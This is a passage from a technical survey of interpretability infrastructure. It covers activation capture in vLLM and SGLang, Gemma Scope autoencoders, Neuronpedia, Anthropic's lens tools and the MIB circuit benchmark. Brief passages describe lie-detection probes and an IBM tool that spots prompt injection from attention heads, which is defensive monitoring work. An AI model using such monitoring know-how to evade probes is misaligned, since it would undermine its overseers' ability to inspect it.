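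The participants mostly used GPT-2 and the 8-billion-parameter model, and only occasionally the 70-billion one, although all three were free. Some asked for larger models, but the requests for new models were mainly for compact ones such as Qwen and Gemma 3. So free access is probably not enough to close the gap in the 184-paper survey. Even when the GPUs are free, experiments on small models are quicker to debug and return less data.

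The project also ran the software on AMD GPUs at a university computing centre, with only minor changes to the model code. The centre's rules caused more trouble, because it allocates GPUs for limited periods, which suits a training job but not a service that has to stay available.

### Why inference servers are hard to hook

Inference servers such as vLLM and SGLang run one model for many requests at once. They can already split a huge model across GPUs, and they support new models quickly. For example, vLLM supported Inkling, a trillion-parameter model from Thinking Machines Lab, from the day it was released, even though Inkling has several unusual components. Inkling runs on four Nvidia GB200 GPUs.

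However, their speed comes from reorganising the computation, which breaks assumptions built into ordinary hooks. The first is that an activation tensor has a separate row for each prompt. Because requests arrive at different times and have different lengths, the server joins the tokens of all current requests end to end and processes them together, which is called dynamic or continuous batching. A hook then receives one long list of vectors from unrelated conversations. The expression `[:, -1]`, which ordinarily selects the last token of every prompt, now selects the last number in every token's vector and raises no error.

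The server also splits long prompts into chunks and runs them in separate passes to limit memory use. Two calls to a hook may therefore come from two parts of the same document.

Tensor parallelism, which splits individual layers across GPUs, causes a different problem. Suppose eight GPUs share an MLP. GPU $r$ computes the activations $a_r$ of its own neurons and multiplies them by its own slice $W_r$ of the output matrix. The MLP's output is the sum

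$$\text{MLP} = \sum_{r=1}^{8} W_r\, a_r$$

When eight GPUs compute a vector as a sum, each holds only one term until they add their results, and then all eight hold the same complete vector. Saving activations before the sum therefore captures only partial results, while saving them from every GPU afterwards produces eight copies. Edits are riskier, because a steering vector added on all eight GPUs before the sum is added eight times.

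Experiments on individual neurons need even more care, because splitting a layer across GPUs can change a neuron's local number. The "truth" and "lie" experiment set the values of neurons 394, 5490 and 8929 in an MLP with 14,336 neurons. If that MLP were split evenly across eight GPUs, these neurons would be on the first, fourth and fifth GPUs, and the last two would have local numbers 114 and 1761.

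CUDA graphs are the hardest part to combine with hooks. A CUDA graph is a recording of the operations that a GPU performs in one pass. Replaying it avoids the delay of launching each operation from Python, which matters most when the model is generating text one token at a time. But a replay doesn't call Python, so PyTorch hooks, which are Python functions, don't run. The researcher can turn the graphs off and lose some speed, or include a GPU operation in the graph that captures the activations.

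In *Enabling Performant and Flexible Model-Internal Observability for LLM Inference*, Yu, Xiong and colleagues (2026) tested hook points in Qwen3-0.6B running on vLLM. They could not capture attention weights, because the fast attention code combines several steps and doesn't store the weights. At most of the other points, capturing an activation left the model's output identical to the last bit. Capturing queries or keys, the vectors from which attention computes its weights, changed the output slightly at 16-bit precision, even though the hook only read values. This happened because the hook separated operations that the compiler would otherwise have merged. The difference disappeared at 32-bit precision.

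### vLLM-Lens: finding the right rows

vLLM-Lens is a plug-in for vLLM that Alan Cooney developed, and the UK AI Security Institute publishes it. Its approach to dynamic batching is easiest to follow with an example. Suppose one pass contains five tokens from request A, one from request B and three from request C. Their nine vectors occupy rows 0 to 8. vLLM keeps a list of the boundaries, here [0, 5, 6, 9], and a second list with the requests' identifiers. If $q_i$ is the $i$-th boundary, that request's vectors are in rows $q_i$ to $q_{i+1}-1$.

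The plug-in reads both lists on every pass. If B asked for steering, it adds B's vector to row 5 and leaves the other rows unchanged. If C asked for activations, it copies rows 6 to 8 to ordinary memory, compresses them without loss and keeps them until C's answer is complete. With tensor parallelism, according to the package's documentation, *vLLM-lens*, the plug-in applies steering on every GPU but copies the residual stream from only one, after the GPUs have combined their results. It then trims surplus activations, because vLLM often processes more tokens than it needs.

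vLLM-Lens can process a request with a probe, a request with a steering vector and an ordinary question in the same batch. The institute's evaluation framework, Inspect, can use the plug-in directly, so a researcher can question a model and probe it in the same test. But vLLM-Lens works only with the residual stream, so researchers who want to reach an attention head or a neuron have to edit its source code.

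vLLM-Lens's developers measured its speed by generating 1,000 completions with OPT-30B from prompts in the Alpaca dataset and saving one layer's residual stream for every token. On one GPU, vLLM-Lens was 8.1 times as fast as Hugging Face's `transformers` with hooks, 10.6 times as fast as the vLLM version of NNsight 0.6.3, and 44.8 times as fast as TransformerLens. It was about 20% slower than vLLM running without saving activations.

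Plain vLLM would have been roughly ten times as fast as `transformers` on this task, so the speed comes from vLLM, and the plug-in loses little of it. The task also suits a server such as vLLM because it involves generating a lot of text. In an earlier comparison by Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues, TransformerLens, NNsight, pyvene and baukit each took about a third of a second to patch one batch of 32 prompts in Llama-3.1-8B, so the choice between these four libraries hardly affects the running time of an experiment of that size.

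The vLLM-Lens developers note that they ran every tool on Isambard, the British computing cluster where they had optimised the plug-in, and that they did not test NNsight's remote execution. They expect the benchmark to understate the plug-in's advantage in audits that mix different techniques in one batch.

The 10.6 figure for NNsight was already out of date when published. A provisional test by the same researchers found a newer development version as fast as vLLM-Lens on one GPU, but 1.9 times slower on four. NNsight 0.8.4, released in November 2026, includes a vLLM runtime. A researcher choosing between the two tools today should probably give the 10.6 figure very little weight.

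The developers also ran much larger models on machines with four H100 GPUs each. They applied three lie-detection probes to 371 role-playing samples.

| Model | Parameters (billions) | Machines | Time (min:s) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Gemma 3 27B | 27 | 1 | 1:58 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 120 | 1 | 1:56 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 671 | 4 | 3:22 |
| GLM-5 | 745 | 5 | 5:43 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 1,000 | 4 | 4:26 |

These times show that a group with 16 H100s can probe a trillion-parameter model in minutes. They don't measure how speed depends on model size, because the models also differ in design and ran on different numbers of GPUs. The results don't include NNsight because its vLLM version ran out of memory in the multi-machine tests.

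### Building the capture into the server

IBM's vLLM Hook is more deployment-oriented. *vLLM Hook v1* (Ko, Fang and colleagues, 2026) describes three components, called workers: one saves hidden states, one saves queries and keys, and one applies steering. A configuration file specifies which layers, heads and token positions they use. Another team can reuse this file to apply the same intervention without repeating the research that found it.

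In one example, vLLM Hook uses 41 attention heads in IBM's Granite 3.1 8B to look for prompt injection, in which text from an outside source is meant to override the model's instructions. The server never stores attention weights, so the tool saves the queries and keys and recomputes the weights for those heads afterwards. A low share of attention on the original instruction suggests an attack. Researchers have to identify the heads beforehand with other software, so vLLM Hook is better suited to using a known mechanism than to discovering one.

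Version 1, from 4 November 2026, preserves vLLM's CUDA graphs by default. It reserves fixed areas of GPU memory for each layer and includes the activation capture or steering in the recorded graphs. Ordinary PyTorch hooks work only with the graphs turned off. Ko and colleagues describe the overhead during text generation as small.

Yu and colleagues use the same principle in DMI-Lib, which works with both vLLM and `transformers`. Its hook points are GPU operations that copy an activation into a reserved buffer, which a separate process empties while the model keeps running. In their tests, DMI-Lib slowed the model by 0.4–6.8% when processing batches offline and by about 6% on average when serving users. If a researcher captures more data than the connection between GPU and main memory can carry, DMI-Lib can either pause the model, which suits someone collecting a complete dataset, or skip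 some requests and lose those samples, which an operator monitoring a live service might prefer.

vLLM can now export hidden states itself, but at a higher cost. ProjectDMX's *DMI vs. vLLM Hidden State Extraction*, from the team behind DMI-Lib, compared the two on Qwen3-4B. With 32 prompts in a batch, vLLM's own method reduced the speed of prompt processing by 41.7%, and DMI-Lib reduced it by 2.7% while capturing about 13 times as much data. Neither figure includes the cost of saving to disk. IBM's *vLLM.hook* adds that vLLM's method has to load a second, smaller model, which takes memory away from the requests.

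Neuronpedia, a public website for exploring models' features, needed both speed and a wide choice of hook points. Its developer, Johnny Lin, released the engine behind the site, interp-engine, in August 2026. *Introducing: interp-engine* (Lin, 2026) lists 34 hook points with the same names for every architecture, while standard vLLM offers only the residual stream. Lin reports over 40 times the throughput of `transformers` on DeepSeek-V4-Flash, but in a demonstration with the same model, interp-engine was about seven times faster. The larger number probably reflects many requests running together, so the speedup for a single prompt is likely to be closer to seven times.

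Lin also compared interp-engine's results with those of `transformers` and other interpretability engines on more than 50 models, and found errors in some of the other engines. The comparison scripts are public, which is valuable because mistakes in these libraries easily go unnoticed. Lin plans to rerun the checks periodically.

They will need rerunning, because vLLM changes even faster than `transformers`. In *Keeping vLLM Production Quality*, Luu (2026) counts 1,918 changes to its main code in June 2026, or 64 a day. Plug-ins depend on internal parts of vLLM that its developers may change at any time. At the time of the vLLM-Lens benchmark, NNsight's vLLM version worked with only one vLLM release. vLLM Hook has already had to move to a new version of the component that runs the model.

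All the speed figures for these tools come from their own developers, who used different models and tasks, so they can't be used to rank the tools. They are still good evidence that capture no longer has to make a server several times slower.

### Three billion activations from Kimi K2 Thinking

Training a sparse autoencoder on a huge model requires far more activations than probing it. In *Interpretability Infrastructure at Frontier Scale*, the interpretability company Goodfire describes how it collected activations from Kimi K2 Thinking, an open-weight model with a trillion parameters. Goodfire wanted one layer's residual stream for 3 billion tokens, roughly half the length of English Wikipedia.

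Goodfire modified SGLang instead of writing a plug-in, and simplified the problem in two ways. First, it used existing texts, so the model only had to read, not generate. Reading is faster because the GPUs can process many tokens of a text at once. It also gains little from CUDA graphs, so Goodfire left them out. Second, Goodfire captured the residual stream after the eight GPUs had combined their results, so it needed no code to reassemble fragments.

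The remaining difficulty was getting the data off the GPU without making the model wait. SGLang first copies each activation to a reserved buffer on the same GPU, which is quick, and adds a small record to a queue. A separate thread waits for that copy to finish and moves the data to main memory. Another thread sorts the vectors by document, works out their positions, compresses them and writes them to disk. For a prompt in chunks, the position of a token in row $t$ of the batch is

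$$p = c + (t - q)$$

where $q$ is the row at which the chunk starts and $c$ is the number of the document's tokens in earlier chunks. An error in $c$ would attach activations to the wrong words, and anyone who later looked up the texts that activate a feature would see the wrong passages.

Each machine, with eight GPUs, processed 14,000 tokens a second. The whole job therefore needed

$$\frac{3{,}000{,}000{,}000}{14{,}000} \approx 214{,}000 \text{ seconds} \approx 60 \text{ hours}$$

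on one machine, or six hours on ten. That is about 480 GPU-hours. At 100 tokens a second, Goodfire's example of a naive speed, a single machine would have taken 347 days. Goodfire also estimates that a simpler method on the same hardware would have taken nearly a week, which would mean about 500 tokens a second per machine if it used all ten.

The compressed activations took up about 33 TB, or 11 KB per token. Kimi K2's residual stream has 7,168 numbers per token, which take 14.3 KB at two bytes each, so compression saved about a quarter. Each machine had to write about 150 MB a second, which ordinary disks can handle. But these activations came from only one layer. Saving all 61 would take about 2,000 TB and require each machine to write more than 9 GB a second. At this scale, a researcher has to decide which layer matters before collecting the data, and has to run the model again if that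 choice is wrong.

Goodfire trained a sparse autoencoder on the model's activations and used its features to steer the model's written reasoning as it was generated. The company shows examples of features and steering but doesn't score them, so the project is better evidence that the pipeline works than that the features are good.

The autoencoder is much easier to share than the data. With 100,000 dictionary entries, for example, its encoder and decoder would take about 2.9 GB at two bytes per number, less than a ten-thousandth of the 33 TB. If a group publishes its autoencoder, others can use it without collecting the data themselves, as long as the same model, layer and choice of text suit them.

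## Published feature dictionaries, lenses and public browsers

Interpretability groups share trained components as well as code, mainly because training a component can take far more compute than using it. Most groups can make their own probes and steering vectors, but few have the compute to train a large set of sparse autoencoders (SAEs). Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2024) explain in *Gemma Scope* that earlier SAEs for modern models usually covered the residual stream at a single layer, and that many were for proprietary models that outsiders couldn't run.

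A team at Google DeepMind trained and published SAEs for every layer of two open models, Gemma 2 2B and 9B. The project used more than 20% of the computing power used to train GPT-3. Activations for 8 billion tokens, taken from one place in one layer of the 9B model, took up about 100 TiB of disk space. As with Kimi K2 Thinking, a trained SAE is much smaller than the stored activations. One with 131,072 dictionary entries for the 9B model's residual stream takes up about 3.8 GB at 32-bit precision.

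Published components also make results easier to compare. Two groups that train SAEs on the same layer will get different dictionaries, and entry 500 in one does not correspond to entry 500 in the other. If the first group makes a claim about an entry in a published SAE, the second can load that entry and test the claim.

### How Google DeepMind trained Gemma Scope

Lieberum and colleagues ran the Gemma 2 models on text like the training data of the first Gemma models. In each layer, they recorded the joined outputs of the attention heads, the output of the MLP, and the residual stream after the MLP. They saved about 20 PiB of activations in total. They calculated that storing these for 10 to 100 days was typically at least ten times cheaper than regenerating them once. Storing them also let the team retrain an SAE whenever they wanted to try other settings.

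The standard SAE loss penalises the size of the coefficients, so it shrinks the coefficients of features that are present as well as removing the rest. Gemma Scope uses a design called JumpReLU, which separates the choice of active features from the estimate of their strength. The encoder computes a provisional coefficient $u_i$ for each dictionary entry and keeps it only if it exceeds a threshold $\theta_i$ that the SAE has learned for that entry. The decoder then rebuilds the activation $h$ from the coefficients $z$ that remain:

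$$u = W_{\text{enc}}h + b_{\text{enc}} \qquad\quad z_i = \begin{cases} u_i & \text{if } u_i > \theta_i \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases} \qquad\quad \hat{h} = W_{\text{dec}}z + b_{\text{dec}}$$

Training minimises the average of

$$\lVert h - \hat{h}\rVert_2^2 + \lambda \lVert z\rVert_0$$

where $\lVert z\rVert_0$ is the number of coefficients that aren't zero. With a threshold of 0.5, for example, a coefficient of 0.4 becomes 0 and one of 0.6 stays at 0.6. A coefficient of 6 adds no more to the penalty than one of 0.6.

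A count is hard to optimise because a tiny change in a threshold usually leaves it unchanged, which makes the gradient zero. The team therefore used an approximate gradient for the thresholds. They also rescaled the activations before training, because activation sizes can vary by several orders of magnitude between layers. Without rescaling, a value of $\lambda$ that suited one layer would be useless in another.

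Anyone training an SAE has to choose its width (the number of dictionary entries), its location and its sparsity. A wider dictionary can include rarer concepts, but it may also split a general concept into several narrow ones. A larger $\lambda$ leaves fewer entries active per token, which makes the result easier to read but usually makes the reconstruction less accurate. Nobody knows the best combination in advance, so the team published many. The 2B model has 26 layers and the 9B model has 42. Training SAEs at three places per layer and in two widths for each model gives 408, not counting extra widths at selected layers. Most come in several levels of sparsity, which brings the total to over 2,000. They contain more than 30 million features, although many probably overlap.

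### Gemma Scope 2 and SAELens

In December 2025 Google DeepMind published a second release, for the Gemma 3 models.

| | Gemma Scope | Gemma Scope 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Models | Gemma 2 2B and 9B; three layers of 27B | Gemma 3 270M, 1B, 4B, 12B and 27B |
| Versions | Base models, plus three layers of the 9B chat model | Base and chat versions of every model |
| Activations stored | About 20 PiB (23 petabytes) | About 110 petabytes |
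| Parameters trained | Hundreds of billions | Over 1 trillion |

The storage and parameter figures for the second release come from its announcement, Google DeepMind's *Gemma Scope 2* (2025). The technical paper, McDougall, Conmy and colleagues' *Gemma Scope 2* (2025), describes several changes to the training. The new loss includes a penalty proportional to $(\lVert z\rVert_0 - L^*)^2$, where $L^*$ is the target number of active entries, so the team could set a target of about 50 instead of adjusting $\lambda$ to reach it. Another penalty removed entries that were active on more than 10% of tokens. For the chat models, the team further trained the base model's SAEs on the chat models' own answers to prompts from two public datasets.

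The release also has many more transcoders. While an SAE reconstructs the activation it receives, a transcoder takes an MLP's input and predicts its output, also using a small number of active features. Transcoders are more useful for tracing circuits because they describe what the MLP does. For the 270M and 1B models, the team also trained cross-layer transcoders, in which a feature can contribute to the MLP outputs of several layers. Their parameter count grows with the square of the number of layers, which is probably why the larger models don't have them.

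Google DeepMind uploaded the components to ten repositories on Hugging Face, one for each version of each model. Each repository has folders for each place and type of component, and each SAE comes with its weights and a configuration file that gives its exact sparsity. For most purposes, Google's *Gemma Scope 2* page for the 4B chat model recommends a width of 64,000 or 256,000 and a medium sparsity of 30 to 60 active entries. The page's sample code tries to load layer 12 from a folder that, according to the technical paper, covers only layers 9, 17, 22 and 29 of this model. The code was probably copied from the page for the 270M model, where that folder does include layer 12.

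The sample code uses SAELens, a library for training and loading SAEs. Joseph Bloom and David Chanin maintain it, according to SAELens' *Training and Analyzing Sparse Autoencoders (SAEs)*. A researcher specifies a release and one SAE in it, such as `layer_16_width_262k_l0_medium`, and SAELens downloads the weights and builds the encoder and decoder. The researcher can then pass in activations from TransformerLens or NNsight and get back a list of active features. SAEs from other software also work once someone has written a small loader for their format. In the notes for version 6, SAELens' developers say they expect most people to use the library to load SAEs rather than train them.

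### Neuronpedia

A downloaded SAE is a set of matrices with no indication of what each feature stands for. Neuronpedia, Lin's website, gives each feature its own page, which shows the texts that activate it most strongly, the output tokens it makes more likely, and how often it is active. Visitors can also type in a sentence and see whether the feature responds. For example, feature 141,630 of an SAE for layer 16 of Gemma 3 27B's chat version has the label "the concept of drift", written by Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. To find out when this feature is active, the site ran the model on 238,145 chat prompts of 512 tokens each, or about 122 million tokens.

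With a public browser, a researcher can check a claim about a feature in a minute without writing any code. The feature's label is only another model's guess, but readers can judge how good the guess is from the texts below it.

According to Neuronpedia, visitors can search more than 50 million features. They can search for labels similar in meaning to a phrase, or run their own text through a model to see which features are most active. They can also steer a model with a feature and compare its answers. In an example from Google DeepMind, a model that normally denies having personal preferences names plundering as its favourite activity when a group of pirate features is turned on. Programs can access everything on the site through an API, which dates from March 2024, and researchers can download the underlying data in bulk.

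Neuronpedia started in the summer of 2023 as a reference for the neurons of GPT-2 small. For a while it was a game in which players wrote explanations of neurons and a language model scored them. In *Neuronpedia is Now Open Source*, Lin (2025) reports that players submitted over 10,000 explanations, half of which scored higher than GPT-4's. The game served only one narrow research question, and Lin dropped it in early 2024 to support researchers more broadly.

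Lin published Neuronpedia's code on 31 March 2025, along with more than 4 TB of data on 11 models. Each collaboration with a research group had required the site's small team to build new features, and the team had become a bottleneck. Researchers can now add the features they need themselves, or run a private copy, for instance to study an SAE they aren't ready to publish. Preparing the code took about two months, during which most other development stopped.

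### From Anthropic's laboratory to open models

Unlike the Garcon write-up, Anthropic's more recent releases usually include code that others can run, components for open models, and a demonstration on Neuronpedia.

The first was circuit tracing, in May 2025. The user supplies a prompt and a model that has transcoders, and the library returns an attribution graph. The graph's nodes are the prompt's tokens, the active features and the likely outputs, and its arrows show how strongly each node contributes to later ones. The method holds the attention weights fixed, so the effect of one transcoder feature on another is linear and the library can calculate it directly. But this also means the graph doesn't explain why a head attended where it did. Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) notes that the graphs for Gemma use the transcoders from Gemma Scope, so Anthropic's fellows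 didn't have to train their own.

At first the library worked with only a few models. Chanin, Hanna and colleagues (2026) report in *Assistant Axis, Gemma Scope 2, SAELens, New Circuit Tracing, and NNsight* that by January 2026 the library could handle any model in `transformers` for which someone wrote a short mapping. The OpenMOSS team at Fudan University has since published a version that includes attention.

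HeadVis, from May 2026, is a viewer for attention heads. It shows the passages in a large collection of text where a given head attends most strongly, along with measurements such as how often the head copies a repeated pattern. In *HeadVis*, Luger, Kamath and colleagues (2026) examined a head in Claude Haiku 3.5 that earlier research had found counting the characters in a line. They found that it also joined the two halves of years such as 1776 and the pieces of long words. The name mover heads from the apple task could also have other functions, since researchers identified them using one narrow type of prompt.

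Anthropic released only the HeadVis interface and a specification for the programs that must supply its data. Anthropic's *headvis* page lists the code as unmaintained. Neuronpedia did the remaining work and within about five weeks had pages for more than 36,000 heads in 37 models (Lin and Chanin, 2026, *HeadVis, plus NLA Contributions and more SAEs*).

Natural language autoencoders (NLAs), also from May 2026, take a single activation and return a few paragraphs of English. An NLA resembles an SAE with text in place of the list of coefficients. One language model, the verbaliser $V$, describes the activation, and a second, the reconstructor $R$, tries to rebuild the activation from the description alone. Training minimises the average of

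$$\lVert h - R(V(h))\rVert_2^2$$

*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) reports that activations reconstructed from the text descriptions account for 60–80% of the variance in the originals. Anthropic used natural language autoencoders when it audited Claude Opus 4.6 before release. An early version sometimes answered English prompts in Russian, and the descriptions suggested that the model represented the user as a Russian speaker. This led the team to faulty training data, in which someone had translated the prompts into English but not the answers.

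The training loss does not require descriptions to be true. NLAs often get the theme right but invent details, for example by naming a particular king when the text mentions only the dynasty. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that a claim was more likely to be true if it appeared at several neighbouring tokens.

Anthropic published the training code and natural language autoencoders (NLAs) for two open models, Gemma 3 27B and Llama 3.3 70B. Each NLA reads only one layer, and running it requires a second model as large as the one under study. Neuronpedia hosts both, with a default limit of 120 requests an hour and 16 tokens per request (Lin and Chanin, 2026, *Natural Language Autoencoders*). That is enough to read a conversation closely but not to scan a large dataset. Outside contributors have since trained NLAs for smaller models, one of them on a consumer GPU with 4 GB of memory.

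The Jacobian lens, or J-lens, followed in July. It also takes one activation, but returns a ranked list of words that the activation tends to make the model say, either immediately or later in the text. Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, start from a simple question: if the residual stream at layer $\ell$ and position $t$ changed slightly, how would the final layer change at that position and every later one? The answer for one pair of positions is a matrix of derivatives, called a Jacobian. They average it over positions and 1,000 prompts:

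$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},\,t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,\,t}}\right], \quad t' \geq t$$

The average removes effects that are specific to one prompt. Multiplying an activation by $J_\ell$ gives an approximate final-layer vector, which the model's own output step turns into scores for every token. In a demonstration on Neuronpedia, a Qwen model must give the number of legs on the animal that spins webs. It answers correctly without writing out any reasoning, and the top word in the lens is "spiders", which appears in neither the question nor the answer.

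A J-lens needs one square matrix per layer. For Llama 3.3 70B, which has 80 layers and a residual stream of 8,192 numbers, the matrices take up about 10.7 GB at two bytes per number, much less than an NLA needs. Neuronpedia had lenses ready for 36 models within a week of the paper's publication. But the lens can only identify concepts expressed by a single token, and its output for roughly the first third of the layers is mostly noise.

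The J-lens may also work badly on small models. *J-Lens*, a post on the forum LessWrong, compared it with the logit lens, an older method that applies the output step directly to a middle layer. The J-lens did worse at all 11 layers tested in GPT-2 small and at 22 of 23 in GPT-2 medium. These results don't refute Gurnee and colleagues, whose main examples come from Claude Sonnet 4.5, a much larger model, but they are a good reason to test the lens on a new model before relying on it.

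Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026) introduced the J++ lens in *Circuits Updates* in October 2026. They found that some positions in the text contributed very noisy derivatives to the J-lens average. They sorted each layer's activations into clusters, computed a Jacobian for each cluster and combined them with learned weights, which mostly served to discard the bad clusters. They also adopted an improvement from the R-lens, a variant published on LessWrong. The result is still one matrix per layer, with the same input and output, so it can replace a J-lens without other code changes. They report that it finds the intermediate steps in a model's reasoning more reliably, but present this as an early result.

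### One model and one set of choices

A component works only with the model it was trained on. An SAE for Gemma 2 doesn't work on Gemma 3, so new ones have to be trained for each generation, and new models have few. Gemma 3 has SAEs for every layer, but for Gemma 4, Lin and Chanin's list from June 2026 has one SAE for each of three models, all at a middle layer. A researcher who wants to follow a feature from layer to layer therefore has to use the older models or train more SAEs.

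Users also inherit the makers' choices of text, width and sparsity. A concept that was rare in the training text may have no entry, in which case its absence is not evidence that the model lacks it. Papers that rely on the same SAE share its gaps, so their agreement is weaker evidence than if each had trained its own. McDougall and colleagues make a partial check possible. For one combination of width and sparsity in each group of SAEs at the selected layers, they published extra copies trained from different random starting points. A feature that appears in all the copies is less likely to be an accident of training. Researchers also dispute whether SAE features are good enough to be worth this effort.

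The laboratories' own models remain closed. Neuronpedia listed 40 models in autumn 2026, none of them Claude or Gemini models. Luger and colleagues explained attention heads in Haiku 3.5 using a dictionary of 10 million features, but the public demonstration covers only some of the model's heads and includes precomputed feature attributions for only a few examples.

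## Scoring circuits and causal variables

The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (MIB), which Mueller and colleagues presented at the ICML machine-learning conference in July 2025, compares methods using the same prompts, intervention and score. It has two tracks. The circuit localization track tests whether a method can find the components and connections that a model uses for a task. The causal variable localization track tests whether a method can find where the model represents one intermediate quantity, such as the carry in an addition.

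### Tasks, models and hidden test sets

Both tracks use the same four tasks.

| Task | What the model has to do | Training examples | Examples in each test set |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| Apple task | Name the person who receives the object | 10,000 | 1,000 |
| Arithmetic | Add or subtract numbers of up to two digits | 34,400 (addition), 17,400 (subtraction) | 1,000 for each operation |
| Multiple choice | Pick the letter of a colour that the question has already given | 110 | 50 |
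| ARC | Answer grade-school science questions | 2,251 (easy), 1,119 (challenge) | 1,188 (easy), 586 (challenge) |

A typical multiple-choice prompt states that a box is brown, asks what color it is and lists four lettered options. The model needs no outside knowledge, so the task isolates the skill of choosing a letter. ARC has the same format but requires some knowledge of science.

Four of the five models are ordinary open-weight models: Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 2 2B, Qwen2.5 0.5B and GPT-2 small. Mueller and colleagues trained the fifth, a small transformer, to contain a circuit they knew in advance. Not every model is tested on every task, because a circuit for something the model can't do would explain very little. GPT-2 small gets 92% on the apple task and 6% on multiple choice, so it is tested only on the apple task. The circuit track has 11 combinations of model and task for the four ordinary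 models.

Each prompt comes with fixed partner prompts, called counterfactual inputs. For the apple task, the circuit track uses the partner in which Mary gives the apple and the correct answer is John.

Anyone can download the training, validation and public test sets. For the private test set, researchers upload their results to a leaderboard, which runs the evaluation. The private apple prompts use different names, places, objects and sentence templates from the public ones, so a method can't do well by fitting the public wording. The multiple-choice test sets are very small. One question out of 50 is worth two percentage points, so a difference of that size between methods probably means nothing.

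### Faithfulness and circuit size

MIB treats a model as a graph whose nodes are attention heads and MLPs. An edge carries one node's output through the residual stream to a later node's input, and a circuit is a subset of these edges. To test a circuit, MIB runs the model on the original prompt but replaces the values on edges outside the circuit with those from the partner prompt. If the circuit contains every edge that matters for the task, the model should still choose Mary.

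Let $m$ be the model's performance on the task, which MIB measures as the logit difference between the right answer to the original prompt and the right answer to its partner. Let $N$ be the whole model, $C$ the circuit and $\varnothing$ the empty circuit, in which every edge carries a replacement value. The faithfulness of the circuit is

$$f(C) = \frac{m(C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(N) - m(\varnothing)}$$

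Suppose the logit difference is 3.0 for the whole model, 0.2 for the empty circuit and 2.4 for the proposed circuit. Then

$$f(C) = \frac{2.4 - 0.2}{3.0 - 0.2} = \frac{2.2}{2.8} \approx 0.79$$

The circuit therefore recovers 79% of the gap between nothing and the whole model.

Faithfulness can also exceed 1. GPT-2 small has heads that make the right name less likely, and a circuit without them might reach a logit difference of 3.6, which gives a faithfulness of 1.21. This is a good result if the goal is to find the parts that help a model do the task well, but not if the goal is to learn what the model actually does, because the circuit leaves out heads that influence the answer. According to Mueller and colleagues, researchers had used "faithfulness" for both goals, sometimes within the same study.

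Size causes a second complication. Most methods give each edge an importance score, and the researcher then picks a cut-off. A generous cut-off makes almost any method look faithful, because the circuit eventually includes most of the model. MIB removes this choice by testing a series of circuits for each method, from 0.1% of the edges up to all of them. If $C_k$ is the circuit that contains a proportion $k$ of the edges, the benchmark's two scores are

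$$\text{CPR} = \int_0^1 f(C_k)\,dk \qquad\qquad \text{CMD} = \int_0^1 \lvert 1 - f(C_k)\rvert\,dk$$

The integrated circuit performance ratio (CPR) is the area under the faithfulness curve, and higher is better. The integrated circuit–model distance (CMD) is the area between that curve and 1, and zero is best. If a method's circuits had a faithfulness of 1.3 at every size, its CPR would be 1.3 and its CMD 0.3. If their faithfulness were 0.7 at every size, its CPR would be 0.7 and its CMD would still be 0.3. A circuit that outperforms the model therefore raises CPR, but it worsens CMD as much as an equal shortfall would.

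MIB compares circuits made of different units by counting a whole node as all of its outgoing edges and a single neuron as the corresponding fraction of those edges.

The integrals weight each circuit size by its share of the range from 0 to 1, so circuits with more than half of the edges account for half of the score, and circuits with 1% or fewer account for a hundredth of it. MIB measures faithfulness at ten sizes and joins the points with straight lines. A method whose circuits fail completely at 1% of the edges and match the model perfectly from 2% upwards would get a CMD of about 0.014, which is close to perfect, even though the small circuits that failed are the ones a person would have some hope of understanding. The same arithmetic explains why random circuits score about 0.75. Their faithfulness stays near 0 until half of the edges are present, and the line then rises to 1.

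### Results for circuits

The most direct way to score an edge is to patch it and measure the change in $m$. This needs a separate run for every edge, so Mueller and colleagues could do it only for the smaller models. Attribution patching estimates the effect instead. If $a$ is an activation on the original prompt and $a'$ the matching activation on the partner prompt, then

$$\text{effect} \approx (a' - a)\cdot\frac{\partial m}{\partial a}$$

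The gradient gives the change in $m$ for a tiny change in $a$, and the formula assumes that the same rate holds all the way to $a'$. It can score every edge at once with a handful of runs, but the assumption often fails. A refinement called integrated gradients therefore averages the gradient over several points between the two prompts (five in MIB).

These are some of the resulting CMD scores, for which lower is better:

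| Method | GPT-2 small, apple | Qwen, apple | Llama, apple | Llama, arithmetic | Llama, ARC easy | Llama, ARC challenge |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Random edges | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.74 | 0.75 | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| Exact patching | 0.02 | 0.49 | – | – | – | – |
| Attribution patching | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.11 | 0.18 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.11 | 0.22 |
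| Integrated gradients, whole nodes | 0.27 | 0.20 | 0.19 | 0.18 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| Learned mask | 0.03 | 0.03 | – | – | – | – |
| Information flow routes | 0.42 | 0.69 | 0.83 | 0.22 | 0.64 | 0.76 |

Mueller and colleagues conclude that integrated gradients perform best on average. On CMD, the method's lead over plain attribution patching is thin (0.068 versus 0.075, averaged over all 11 combinations) and comes entirely from Qwen on the apple task. Without that result, plain attribution patching would be slightly ahead. The evidence is much stronger on CPR, where *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) reports higher scores for integrated gradients in all 11 combinations.

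A circuit can also behave very differently from the full model. For Gemma on the apple task, integrated gradients reach a CPR of 3.20, so the circuits' logit differences are, on average, more than three times the whole model's on this scale. The method's CMD for the same task is 0.04, so the two scores must describe different circuits. Each edge's importance has a sign, so a researcher can build one series of circuits from the most helpful edges and another from the edges with the largest effects in either direction, and neither series alone is "the" circuit for the task.

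Exact patching doesn't always score highest, which is surprising because the other methods only approximate it. One reason may be that Mueller and colleagues ran it on fewer examples because it was so slow. Another may be that it measures edges one at a time. Patching an edge from a name mover head may do very little if a backup head compensates, even though patching both would ruin the answer. Attribution patching has the same weakness. The learned mask avoids it by training on-off switches for many edges together, but it uses too much memory for the larger models and still didn't score highest.

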